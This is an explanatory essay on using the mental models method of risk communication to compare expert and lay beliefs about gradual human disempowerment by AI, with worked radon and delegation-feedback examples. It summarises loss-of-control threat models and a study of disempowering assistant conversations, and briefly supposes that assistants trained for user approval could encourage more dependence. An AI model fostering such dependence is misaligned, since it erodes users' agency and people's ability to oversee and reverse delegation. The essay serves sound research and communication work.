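# The mental models approach to comparing expert and public beliefs about AI risk

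## The method and the slow changes it might be applied to

The mental models approach is a method of risk communication, which gives people the information they need to make decisions about possible harms. Researchers draw a causal diagram of what specialists know about a hazard, interview lay people about the same hazard, and compare the two to decide what a message should contain. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom, Cynthia Atman and others at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed the method around 1990 for hazards such as radon gas in homes. No published study appears to have applied the full method to the slow social changes that artificial intelligence may bring, and it is unclear how well it would work there.

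An AI researcher and a van driver may both say that AI worries them. The researcher fears that firms and governments will need people less and less, and will in time stop answering to them. The driver fears losing his job to a self-driving van, and has a vaguer fear about robots. A pollster would record the same answer for both. But because they have different accounts of how the harm would come about, they might want different remedies. The researcher might want limits on what public offices hand over to machines, while the driver might want a ban on driverless vans, and each could find the other's remedy irrelevant.

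The driver's worry about work is common. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expect more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58 to 63 per cent.

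Lay people also worry about things other than jobs and robots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, people who saw high risks explained why in their own words, and they most often cited the erosion of human skills and connections. This is much closer to the researcher's fear, but we can't tell from the answers whether it is the same fear, because someone may expect children to forget how to write an essay without having considered that a government might stop needing citizens who can write one.

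### What a mental model is

A mental model is the set of beliefs about causes that a person uses to explain and predict how something behaves. For example, a man may turn a thermostat far up because he believes a higher setting will warm a cold room faster. In most houses this belief is wrong, but it still guides what he does. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, a 2021 paper on a way of recording such beliefs, describes mental models as simplified pictures of reality that can be incomplete or inaccurate and that tend to change. Hagemann and Scholderer, who studied how people think about a genetically engineered potato, include value judgements and uncertainty in mental models as well as facts.

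A list of opinions leaves out the links between beliefs. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* (1997) gives an example. In 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Roper polls from about the same time found that the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and put chemical waste and water pollution first. The rankings show that the two groups disagreed but don't explain why, and a low rank could have several causes. Some people had never heard of radon, including 39 per cent of people in Georgia. Others misunderstood it. Kara Morgan (not Granger Morgan) and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, recall interviews in which people took radon for a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic material at an abandoned industrial site, though a householder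 can readily fix the problem. A family that believes its house is permanently contaminated has little reason to pay for a test, so telling them that the problem can be fixed might help more than telling them that radon is dangerous.

Strong concern about a risk can mislead people as badly as weak concern. Bostrom found it apparently common for people to think that getting rid of spray cans would substantially reduce global warming. Someone who believes this may be as worried as any climate scientist and still support a measure that does almost nothing. The M-Tool paper cites climate change research in which the causes people blamed predicted the policies they preferred. Such beliefs are decision-relevant, meaning that correcting them would change what a person should choose. Researchers using the mental models approach look for these beliefs and can ignore the many errors that don't affect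 what people should choose.

### Where the approach came from

The original project deliberately mixed disciplines. In the preface to their handbook *Risk Communication* (Cambridge University Press, 2002), Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman credit Fischhoff, Greg Fischer and Emilie Roth with the psychology, Lester Lave with the economics, and Morgan and Indira Nair with the natural science and engineering. Bostrom and Atman were among the project's doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. The National Science Foundation provided the core funding. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the electricity industry, gave additional money, which is relevant because the hazards the group studied included the fields around power lines.

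Fischhoff had watched the field pass through cruder stages, the earliest of which he titles "All We Have to Do Is Get the Numbers Right". In that stage, he writes, specialists concentrated on running their technology and saw no need to talk about its risks as long as they kept those risks at acceptable levels. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), the handbook's second chapter, describes the usual routine once organisations did start to talk. Communicators asked technical experts what people should be told, then sent the draft to staff or expert committees for approval. Nobody involved had to find out what the audience already believed. If readers came away confused or annoyed, the communicators could conclude that the readers were at fault, because the communicators had done everything expected of them.

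Experts are poor judges of what a novice needs. In *Assessing what to address in science communication*, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) point out that years of practice make specialist knowledge feel intuitive, so experts forget what it was like to lack it and write as if for themselves. Engineers, for instance, say "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year. People who hear the phrase think such a flood is more likely and more predictable than people who hear the percentage do. Neither wording helps them much, because they mostly want to know how deep the water would be in their home.

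The interviews sometimes show that the experts have misunderstood the problem. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya, where farmers were rejecting a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses and could reduce food poisoning. The experts had not realised that shoppers feared the chemicals and so did not want the treated birds. Even a clear leaflet teaching farmers about bacteria would not have addressed that fear.

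### The steps

Researchers first identify the science relevant to the decisions people face and draw it as an influence diagram, called the expert model, in which an arrow between two factors means that knowing one should change expectations about the other. They then interview members of the intended audience, starting with open questions, and follow up with a confirmatory questionnaire, a structured survey that measures how common each belief is. Comparing the answers with the expert model shows gaps, which are parts of the model that people do not mention or know, and misconceptions, which are beliefs that conflict with it. The researchers then write a message that addresses both, and test it.

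Sources number these steps differently. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff count five and do not list the questionnaire. Boase and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, also count five, with the questionnaire third. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom count four because they treat the interviews and survey as one step. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* (2015) has three, which identify how people should make a decision, how they actually make it, and what would help, with testing afterwards. The work is much the same under any of these counts, except that a study without the questionnaire can show that a belief exists but not how many people hold it.

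Many studies use only part of the sequence. Boase and colleagues found more than 100 papers that applied the approach, many of which stopped before writing a message. Hagemann and Scholderer, for example, mapped how experts and the public saw the risks and benefits of a low-toxin potato but did not write a message. Morgan and colleagues ask readers to treat their handbook as a field guide rather than a cookbook, and to innovate where the standard methods do not fit.

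### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, with no single takeover event. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and made their case that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that incremental improvements in AI would be enough, even if no AI system ever sought power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to run, and competitive machine substitutes would remove that need. They consider the objection that new technology has usually left people better off, and reply, in effect, that institutions needed people throughout that history.

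The thesis relies mainly on two conditions. One is dependence, in which people or institutions can no longer do without AI systems except with great difficulty or loss. Suppose a small firm gives its bookkeeping to an AI system and the accounts improve. The bookkeeper retires, nobody replaces her, and after some years no one in the office can close the books unaided. The firm can still cancel the service, but it would have to rebuild the skill first.

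Leverage is the influence people have because firms and states need their work, taxes, purchases or consent. A bus company bargains with its drivers because a strike would stop the buses. Once most of the buses drive themselves, a strike has little effect, even if the remaining drivers still have a union and a contract. People can lose leverage without becoming dependent on AI, as when a company automates the job of a driver who has never used a chatbot. A surgeon who cannot work without AI tools may still have leverage because the hospital cannot work without her.

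*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or disable civilisation, describes an end state that need not look like a disaster, in which people are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation goes. Formal authority could survive, with people still voting and ministers still signing documents. The paper calls this permanent disempowerment only if people have lost effective influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. It also concedes that judging the loss depends partly on values, because somebody has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

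The thesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in gradual scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. Such disputes are a difficulty for the mental models approach, which, as Boase and colleagues note, assumes that a scientifically accurate expert model is closer to the truth than the public's beliefs. That is reasonable for radon, which specialists can measure, but nobody has measured a society that lost its influence to AI. Bostrom warned in 1997 that misconceptions and disagreements can be difficult to tell apart even for physical hazards. Some people told interviewers that they could feel the fields from power lines, which might have been taken for a disagreement about circumstances but was probably an error. With AI, researchers seem more likely to make the opposite mistake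 and classify a reasonable doubt about the thesis as a misconception.

### Why slow change is hard to see

If gradual disempowerment happens, no single event will mark it. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can remember an instance of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and Bostrom lists it among the influences on lay judgements of risk. People can easily recall air crashes, but they would have hardly any instances to recall from a decade in which ministries consulted slightly fewer people each year.

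A gradual loss of control would have no single culprit either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and describes how loss of control at that scale can build up from local delegations, many of them rational. The firm with the AI bookkeeper did nothing foolish. Its decision becomes worrying only when combined with many similar decisions that the firm does not control and probably does not know about.

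People hand consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems appear more capable, efficient or reliable, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Often they will be, and someone who looks at each step separately sees an improvement. The benefits come immediately, while any harm comes later and may fall on other people.

In October 2026 CBS News introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience in a story headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The headline is a guess about what readers know, and the mental models approach is meant to replace such guesses with evidence. People may have heard every part of the argument without connecting them, in which case they would need a very different message from one that starts at the beginning.

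A householder who learns about radon can test the house. Most choices about dependence and leverage instead fall to people as citizens, a role *Risk Communication* allows for, or to those who decide what a workplace hands over to AI. An expert diagram has to connect to these choices. It comes first, together with the question of what specialists believe about the causes, because the interviews, surveys and message tests depend on it. At each stage, the available evidence comes from work on other hazards, especially climate change, where researchers have taken the method much further, and from studies of AI that supply part of what the method would require.

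## How the expert diagram is built

An influence diagram shows on one page the choices a person faces, what she does not know and what she cares about. For example, a householder who has heard about radon can pay for a test and, depending on the result, pay for a repair. She does not know how much radon is in her house, and she cares about her family's health and her savings. According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2001), the third chapter of the Carnegie Mellon handbook, decision analysts, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, developed these diagrams so that experts and decision makers could share a summary of a problem.

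### Nodes and arrows

The standard form has three types of node. In the notation of *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023), squares are decisions, circles are chance events and diamonds are values, meaning outcomes the person wants or wants to avoid. The householder's diagram has two squares, "test" and "repair", each with the options yes and no. It has two circles, the radon level in the house and the reading on the test, each either high or low. Its one diamond is the total cost in dollars, which includes a figure for harm to health.

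*Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) explains that an arrow's meaning depends on the node it enters. An arrow into a diamond means that the outcome depends on the factor at the other end. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities there may depend on that factor. An arrow into a square means only that the person will know the factor when she chooses. In the radon diagram, an arrow runs to the repair decision from the reading but not from the radon level itself, because nobody can see or smell radon and the householder must rely on the reading.

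Each circle comes with probabilities. If no arrow enters it, it needs only one set, such as a 7 per cent chance of a high level and a 93 per cent chance of a low one. If arrows do enter it, it needs a set for each combination of the factors that feed it. Suppose a test picks up nine high houses in ten and never gives a false alarm. The "reading" circle then holds a 90 per cent chance of a high reading for a high house, and zero for a low one. Multiplying along the arrow gives the chance that a house is high and the test shows it: 0.07 × 0.9, or 6.3 per cent. Once the decisions are fixed, the same rule covers a diagram of any size:

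P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each x is a chance event, the vertical bar means "given", and the parents of an event are the nodes with arrows into it. The rule lets specialists divide the work. A geologist can estimate how many houses in a district have high levels without knowing how a test kit works, and the manufacturer can estimate the kit's error rate without knowing anything about the district.

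The rule also explains why the standard form has no cycles, meaning routes along the arrows that return to their starting point. Working out the product requires listing the nodes so that each comes after its parents, and *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (2013) notes that such a list exists only if there is no cycle. If the chance of A depended on B and the chance of B depended on A, neither could be listed first, and multiplying their two tables might not even give probabilities that add up to one. Decisions can also create cycles, when a choice affects events that in turn affect something the person was supposed to know before choosing. Researchers who expect feedback can draw a causal loop diagram instead, as *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients' Demand for Low-Value Care* did with Dutch experts,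 but they can't calculate probabilities from it in this way.

### What an arrow leaves open

An arrow in an influence diagram can show that one fact is evidence about another, though readers may take it for a cause. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* describes the ordinary influence diagram as a representation of conditional independence, which concerns what you can learn about one fact from another. An analyst who recalculated the tables could reverse the arrow between the radon level and the test reading, because a high reading is evidence of a high level even though it does not cause it. In practice, researchers using the mental models approach mostly draw causes, because they want to find where someone could intervene. For example, Rogers, Rardin and colleagues (2019) wanted their diagram in *Communicating Arsenic's Risks* to cover the causes, consequences and points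 of control of arsenic exposure from well water and food.

Strictly, an arrow between two circles means only that one factor might bear on the other. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) points out that an analyst can therefore add such arrows without changing what the diagram means. Leaving an arrow out makes a stronger claim. If no arrow runs from soil type to the test reading, the diagram implies that once you know the radon level in the house, knowing the soil type tells you nothing more about the reading. Arrows are much easier to argue about, but a specialist reviewing a draft should probably spend as much time on the missing ones.

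An arrow also doesn't show how strong an influence is. A major factor and a trivial one can point to the same outcome and look identical in the diagram. Bostrom makes the related point that causal accounts in general can establish that two risks are real without showing which is more serious. Only probabilities and values can show that, and many expert models in this tradition have neither. Rogers and colleagues' arsenic diagram, for instance, consists only of named factors and arrows.

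### From a decision to a draft

Researchers start by identifying the decisions the audience faces. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend asking members of the audience about their goals and options before asking scientists what they know, then going back and forth between the two groups. The handbook also has experts help identify the options, because they know what can reduce a risk. A householder who has never heard of radon repairs, for example, could hardly list them as an option. These decisions then limit what goes into the diagram. Without them, researchers would have no obvious place to stop, since a radon expert knows far more than a householder needs.

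The researchers then gather the scientific evidence and draft the diagram. Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) define and use two strategies for this in *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*. With the assembly method, people list every relevant factor they can think of, then work out how the factors connect. With the exposure-to-effects method, they start from a template that follows the physical or biological mechanism, so the diagram runs from the source of the hazard to the harm and a missing link is easy to notice. Assembly seems to produce a messier diagram but to be better at catching factors that don't fit the expected chain.

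Rogers and colleagues used assembly in 2016, when they gathered about ten specialists, among them epidemiologists, biologists, microbiologists and an engineer, and asked them to write down all the factors that affect a person's exposure to arsenic. The specialists put each factor on a sticky note and sorted the notes into groups, each of which became a node. They then joined the nodes with arrows. After several hours they had a diagram in four areas (water, food, biomarkers and effects) that was too large to print legibly on a page. It covered in detail biomarkers, the traces that arsenic leaves in the body, and new research on the microbiome, but a family with a private well can do little with this information.

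Later that year the team held another workshop, with officials from state health and environmental offices, and narrowed the question to exposure from drinking water. The officials talked mostly about what people do with their wells. Their diagram had seven links to water testing, ten to treatment and six to how much water people drink, all things a household can change. Because both the question and the group had changed, it's unclear how much of the difference came from the officials' experience. Even so, if the team had stopped after the first workshop, its diagram would have had much more about medicine and less about wells. The team finally merged similar nodes from the two diagrams and kept 35 for interviews.

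No single participant needs to have had the whole diagram in mind. The handbook allows for this, and describes building an expert model as a creative act that forces specialists to think systematically about how their field fits together. But this does not fit neatly with decision analysis, where an influence diagram represents the beliefs and preferences of a single decision maker (*Efficient Value of Information Computation*, 2013). A pooled expert model is therefore something like the beliefs of an imaginary person who has read everything and talked to everyone. Such a person is easy to imagine for radon, but it is less clear what she would believe about AI, because specialists disagree about which arrows exist.

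The draft can still change after the experts approve it. If lay people raise a relevant factor that the experts missed, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff add it to the expert model and, if necessary, recruit a scientist who knows about it.

### Experts in person or on paper

Some teams build the expert diagram without interviewing any experts. Pui, Nicol and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors*, asked workers in British Columbia about the diesel exhaust they breathe on the job. The researchers took the expert view from research papers and safety agencies' websites, partly because their budget was small. They cite one earlier team that interviewed US Army Corps engineers about floods and another that built its account of wildland fires from the literature.

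Building the diagram from published literature is inexpensive, and anyone can check the sources. It also keeps the diagram from reflecting the particular interests of workshop participants. But researchers publish on what interests them, and practical knowledge of the kind the New Hampshire officials had may not be in any journal. Using papers alone also gives experts no chance to object to how the findings have been connected.

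Vonken and colleagues' study gives some idea of what experts add. The team drafted its model of antibiotic resistance from two official websites, one Dutch and one European, and then discussed it with three specialists. An expert in infection prevention contributed causes and solutions from that field, including patient factors. Another specialist added other solutions, such as vaccinating hospital staff. All three then judged the model a good representation. Their approval is fairly weak evidence, because the specialists had seen example models beforehand and all kept to the template's order of causes, consequences and actions. The team had also told them that the model should show health professionals' perceptions, which is odd for a model meant to be the standard against which perceptions are compared.

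Experts can also help after interviews have begun. Pui and colleagues had three specialists helping with their questionnaire, and halfway through the 30 interviews these specialists suggested asking workers whether they knew the actual level of diesel exhaust at their workplace. Of the 15 workers still to be interviewed, 14 did not know. The first 15 were never asked. A fuller discussion at the start might have produced the question in time for all 30 interviews, but testing this directly would require both kinds of model for the same hazard, and none of these teams built both.

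A small team can sensibly compromise by drafting the diagram from the literature and then showing it to specialists from different fields, including some who deal with the hazard in practice. This was roughly the Dutch procedure, and holding three conversations takes little time.

### A radon calculation

*Risk Analysis and Human Behavior* includes an expert diagram of radon's health effects in a house with a crawl space. Researchers judged lay mental models against this diagram. The householder's diagram is small, but it shows how a false belief can change a choice.

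Suppose, for illustration, that a house has a 7 per cent chance of a high radon level. This is close to the EPA's estimate, in *Radon in Homes, Schools and Buildings*, that nearly one in 15 American homes has a level that should be reduced. Suppose also that a test costs $30, a repair costs $1,500, and a high level left unrepaired does harm that the householder values at $10,000. For simplicity, the test never errs and the repair removes all of the harm.

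If she does nothing, her expected cost is 0.07 × $10,000, or $700. If she tests and repairs only when the reading is high, it is $30 + 0.07 × $1,500, or $135. These figures are averages over many such houses. Among 100 of them, seven would have high readings. Testing all 100 and repairing those seven would cost $13,500, while doing nothing would lead to $70,000 worth of harm.

Some people told interviewers that radon contaminates a house permanently. A neighbour who believes this thinks a repair would waste money, so if he tests, he pays $30 and still expects $700 of harm.

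| Choice | Expected cost if repair works | Expected cost if contamination is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $700 | $700 |
| Test, repair if high | $135 | $835 |
| Test, never repair | $730 | $730 |
| Repair without testing | $1,500 | $2,200 |

Given his belief, the neighbour's best choice is to do nothing. He may be logical and as worried about cancer as anyone else. Even if he doubled his estimate of the harm, he would still see no use for a test. But repair does work, so the middle column describes his actual situation, and his belief costs him $565 on average.

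Decision analysts measure the information value of a test by solving the same problem with and without the observation and comparing the results. For the householder who knows that repair works, a free test would reduce the expected cost from $700 to $105, so she should be willing to pay up to $595 for one. The test has no information value for her neighbour, because no reading would change what he does.

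### Which beliefs to keep

The same arithmetic can show which mistaken beliefs affect the best choice. Suppose another householder knows that repair works but thinks only 2 per cent of houses have high levels. She expects to pay $60 if she tests and $200 if she doesn't, so she tests. Testing first is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of high levels between about 0.35 per cent and 98 per cent, so a leaflet that taught her the right percentage would correct her belief without changing her behaviour.

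Other errors are nearly as harmless. Someone who thinks a repair costs $5,000 should still test, since the expected cost is $380 with testing and $700 without. Someone who doubts that repairs work well should still test if he thinks they remove at least about a fifth of the harm. The assumption that the test is perfect also matters little. If the test misses one in ten houses with high levels, the expected cost of testing rises from $135 to about $195. The belief in permanent contamination matters more because it implies that repair has no benefit.

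Researchers can prune the diagram by asking, for each node, whether any plausible mistake about it would change the person's decision. For a householder deciding whether to buy a radon test, they can remove the route by which the gas gets through a crawl space and most of the biology of lung cancer. They need to keep the facts that her house might be affected, that a cheap test would show this, and that a repair would fix it. A contractor planning the repair would need to know about the crawl space, so the same hazard requires different diagrams for different people.

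*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows that, along a simple chain of chance events, the value of learning about an event generally falls with its distance from the outcome. This supports pruning the events farthest from the outcome, but only as a first pass. A man who thinks radon comes only from industrial waste and lives nowhere near any will believe his own risk is almost zero and skip the test. His mistake is about the start of the chain, but it matters as much as his neighbour's mistake about repairs.

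Unlike the other numbers, the $10,000 depends partly on how bad the householder judges the harm to be. An expert can tell her how likely a high level is, but if she valued the harm at less than about $1,930, the test would no longer be worth $30 to her, and she would not be making a mistake about radon. When researchers put a value node in an expert model, their judgment of that value is no more authoritative than hers.

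Pruning matters because messages are short. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications* (2001), the handbook's sixth chapter, Morgan and colleagues observe that interviews and questionnaires typically reveal many more gaps and misconceptions than one message can address, so communicators have to set priorities. Few teams have all the probabilities they would need to calculate those priorities. Fischhoff (2011), in *Communicating About Analysis*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, warns that following formal procedures slavishly can undermine people's work, and recommends using the principles to organise thought. Rough numbers are often enough, as the wide margins in the radon example suggest. Researchers also have a reason to prune late. If they cut everything that looks irrelevant before they interview anybody, they may cut the factor the audience cares about most, as experts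 could easily have done with the Kenyan shoppers' fear of chemicals.

The analysis so far applies to people facing a particular decision. Fischhoff also considers people who want to understand a situation in case a decision arises later. For them he suggests sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a prediction would change if one node or arrow were different. In his example, a country's political stability might depend heavily on the health of its main industries and very little on another factor. A citizen who wonders whether people like her are losing leverage as AI spreads is closer to this second group. She isn't deciding whether to buy a $30 test, and the most useful thing to tell her might be which few developments would show that her leverage was shrinking.

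## What specialists say causes dependence and lost leverage

Nobody appears to have published an expert diagram of dependence and lost leverage, but researchers could draft most of one from existing work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. It relies on reasoning and historical parallels, with very little measurement, so a diagram based on it should record how strong the evidence is for each link.

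The links form two chains, both involving delegation (people handing tasks or decisions to AI). A link is "observed" here if researchers have measured it, or at least its outcome. It is "argued" if specialists describe a mechanism, perhaps with a historical parallel, and "conjectured" if it depends on AI systems or governments unlike any that exist now.

| Chain | Link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Cheaper AI → more delegation | Delegation observed, its causes argued |
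| Dependence | More delegation → lost skills | Argued |
| Dependence | Lost skills → higher cost of reversal | Argued |
| Dependence | Higher cost of reversal → more delegation | Argued |
| Leverage | More delegation → less need for human labour | Argued for some work, conjectured for most |
| Leverage | Less need for labour → weaker bargaining power | Argued |
| Leverage | Weaker bargaining power → less responsive institutions | Argued, with parallels in oil states |
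| Leverage | Less responsive institutions → more delegation | Conjectured |

### From cheaper AI to dependence

Kulveit and colleagues expect delegation to grow mainly because of cost. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing it uses. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, and few such requirements apply to AI. A firm that insists on close human supervision would therefore lose business to rivals that don't. This assumes that the rivals' systems make good enough decisions, since competition would favour the cautious firm if unsupervised systems made expensive mistakes.

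Skills could start to disappear before AI can do the work. Suppose a hospital expects AI to read most scans in ten years. It may train fewer radiologists now, and medical students may choose other specialities. The resulting shortage would make the hospital depend on AI, so the forecast would be partly self-fulfilling. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, but offer no measurements of it. An expert diagram therefore needs arrows to lost skills from both the expectation of better AI and delegation itself. Lost skills may be the easiest part of either chain to test, because researchers can take the tool away and see how well people work without it.

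Reversing dependence on AI can become hard even for someone who has kept every skill. If much of social and cultural life runs through AI systems, a person who avoids them loses contact with other people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. The expert diagram should therefore have at least two arrows into the difficulty of reversal, one from lost skills and one from other people's use of AI. A message that covered only practising skills would leave out the second cause.

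### Delegation and reliance in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, though this is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

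The team asked whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The 0.018 per cent figure is probably too low, because it depends mostly on people returning to the same conversation to express regret.

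The researchers rated reliance separately and found 3,850 conversations in which it was moderate or severe. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, or worried about running out of messages. Dependence was directly observed in these individuals, but many of them seem to have been in serious difficulty already, and we can learn little from their conversations about a firm that no longer knows how to do its own accounts.

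The study is even less informative about leverage. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations, and less than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But the rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless to the user's agency, so a programmer who handed all her coding to Claude could get the lowest rating even though her employer might soon need fewer programmers. The low rates for technical work are therefore not evidence for or against the leverage chain.

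Sharma and colleagues also count a lost skill only if a person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on that judgement. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. The rule is useful for pruning the diagram, but a study of dependence should also include skills that people need to check an AI system or to replace it.

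Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If companies train assistants to win such approval, the assistants may come to encourage more delegation. The share of these conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not say why, but a change in who sends feedback might explain it. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

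### From delegation to lost leverage

Labour's share of American national output stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues use. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic in that time, and people moved into other work. The leverage chain holds only if people stop being able to move into other work in this way. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Someone who expects people to remain better than AI at some large class of work will reject this link in the leverage chain, but can still accept the whole dependence chain.

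Wages may be a poor warning sign of lost leverage. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by other economists' simulations, in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. If the model is roughly right, people who judge their leverage by their pay would notice its loss late. They might learn more from whether a strike in their industry could still stop production.

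The next two links concern the leverage people have when others need them. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott, and taxpayers and soldiers can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. They also cite governments funded by oil revenue, which can ignore citizens more easily because they tax them less.

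The oil parallel is the closest thing to evidence that lost leverage makes a government less responsive, but it isn't conclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so institutions that people built while they had leverage may outlast it, though it's unclear for how long. A government that needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes would be a more extreme case than any oil state, since even oil states need people to staff the police and the army.

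The chain becomes a feedback loop if unresponsive institutions then delegate more to AI. Officials have reason to delegate because AI systems work around the clock and, if the officials can control them, do not take bribes, build up rival power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of that money lobbying for more of it, much as tobacco companies paid to influence both laws and public attitudes. But these reasons apply to any institution, and the claim that unresponsive ones would delegate more than responsive ones is mostly conjecture.

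### How the published pathways differ

Other writers have described similar pathways with different endings. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) starts from AI with general capabilities, which spreads widely and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford their basic needs. The pathway in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* starts when important decisions pass to AI. People then lose meaningful agency and finally any realistic way of getting it back, and jobs are not part of the sequence.

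Kulveit and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. In "relative disempowerment", they may live comfortably but have less and less say. A study of lay beliefs should keep these apart because they call for different remedies. Generous state payments could prevent the poverty in Chin's pathway, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments might further reduce leverage, because citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their income. A van driver who wants a basic income in case he loses his job may be right that it would protect his income, but he may not have thought about how it could affect his leverage.

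*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation alone does not lead to permanent disempowerment if humans keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. An expert diagram could easily leave out these safeguards. The paper also requires separate evidence for each arrow.

Chin offers the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a historical parallel. Automated trading had spread for years without such an event. Then American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. The case shows that a slow build-up can end in a sudden failure, but it is a weak guide to permanent loss because the market recovered.

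A team that built its expert model by pooling these papers could easily count one argument several times. Chin took the gradual pathway from *Gradual Disempowerment*, and half the people who wrote the Claude study also helped write that paper. Agreement between the sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the team would need to seek out critics.

### Drawing a loop without a cycle

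Both chains lead back to delegation, but an influence diagram used to calculate probabilities can't contain a cycle. Chin describes gradual loss of control as non-linear, a category that includes feedback loops, but the steps in Chin's pathway run in one direction.

The usual remedy is to give each factor a separate node for each period of time. Delegation this year can then affect how responsive a ministry is this year, which can affect delegation next year. No arrow runs backwards in time, so there is no cycle:

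delegation₁ → responsiveness₁ → delegation₂ → responsiveness₂ → delegation₃ → …

If D stands for delegation and R for responsiveness, the multiplication rule for influence diagrams gives:

P(D₁, R₁, D₂, R₂, …) = P(D₁) × P(R₁ | D₁) × P(D₂ | R₁) × P(R₂ | D₂) × …

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ministry delegates either heavily or lightly in each period. It has a 50 per cent chance of being unresponsive to citizens in a period when it delegates heavily, and a 10 per cent chance when it delegates lightly. Its chance of delegating heavily in the next period is 20 per cent if it was responsive and 60 per cent if it was unresponsive.

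If the chance of heavy delegation starts at 20 per cent, the chance that the ministry is unresponsive in the first period is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The chance of heavy delegation in the second period is then 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.6, or about 27 per cent. Repeating the calculation raises it to 28 per cent and then to just under 29 per cent, where the feedback loop levels off.

The result changes if delegation is permanent because the staff who could take the work back have left. Permanent delegation adds an arrow from delegation in one period to delegation in the next. The last two columns show the chance of heavy delegation in that case, without and with the feedback from unresponsiveness.

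| Period | Reversible, with feedback | Permanent, no feedback | Permanent, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 49% | 54% |
| 4 | 29% | 59% | 65% |
| 5 | 29% | 67% | 73% |

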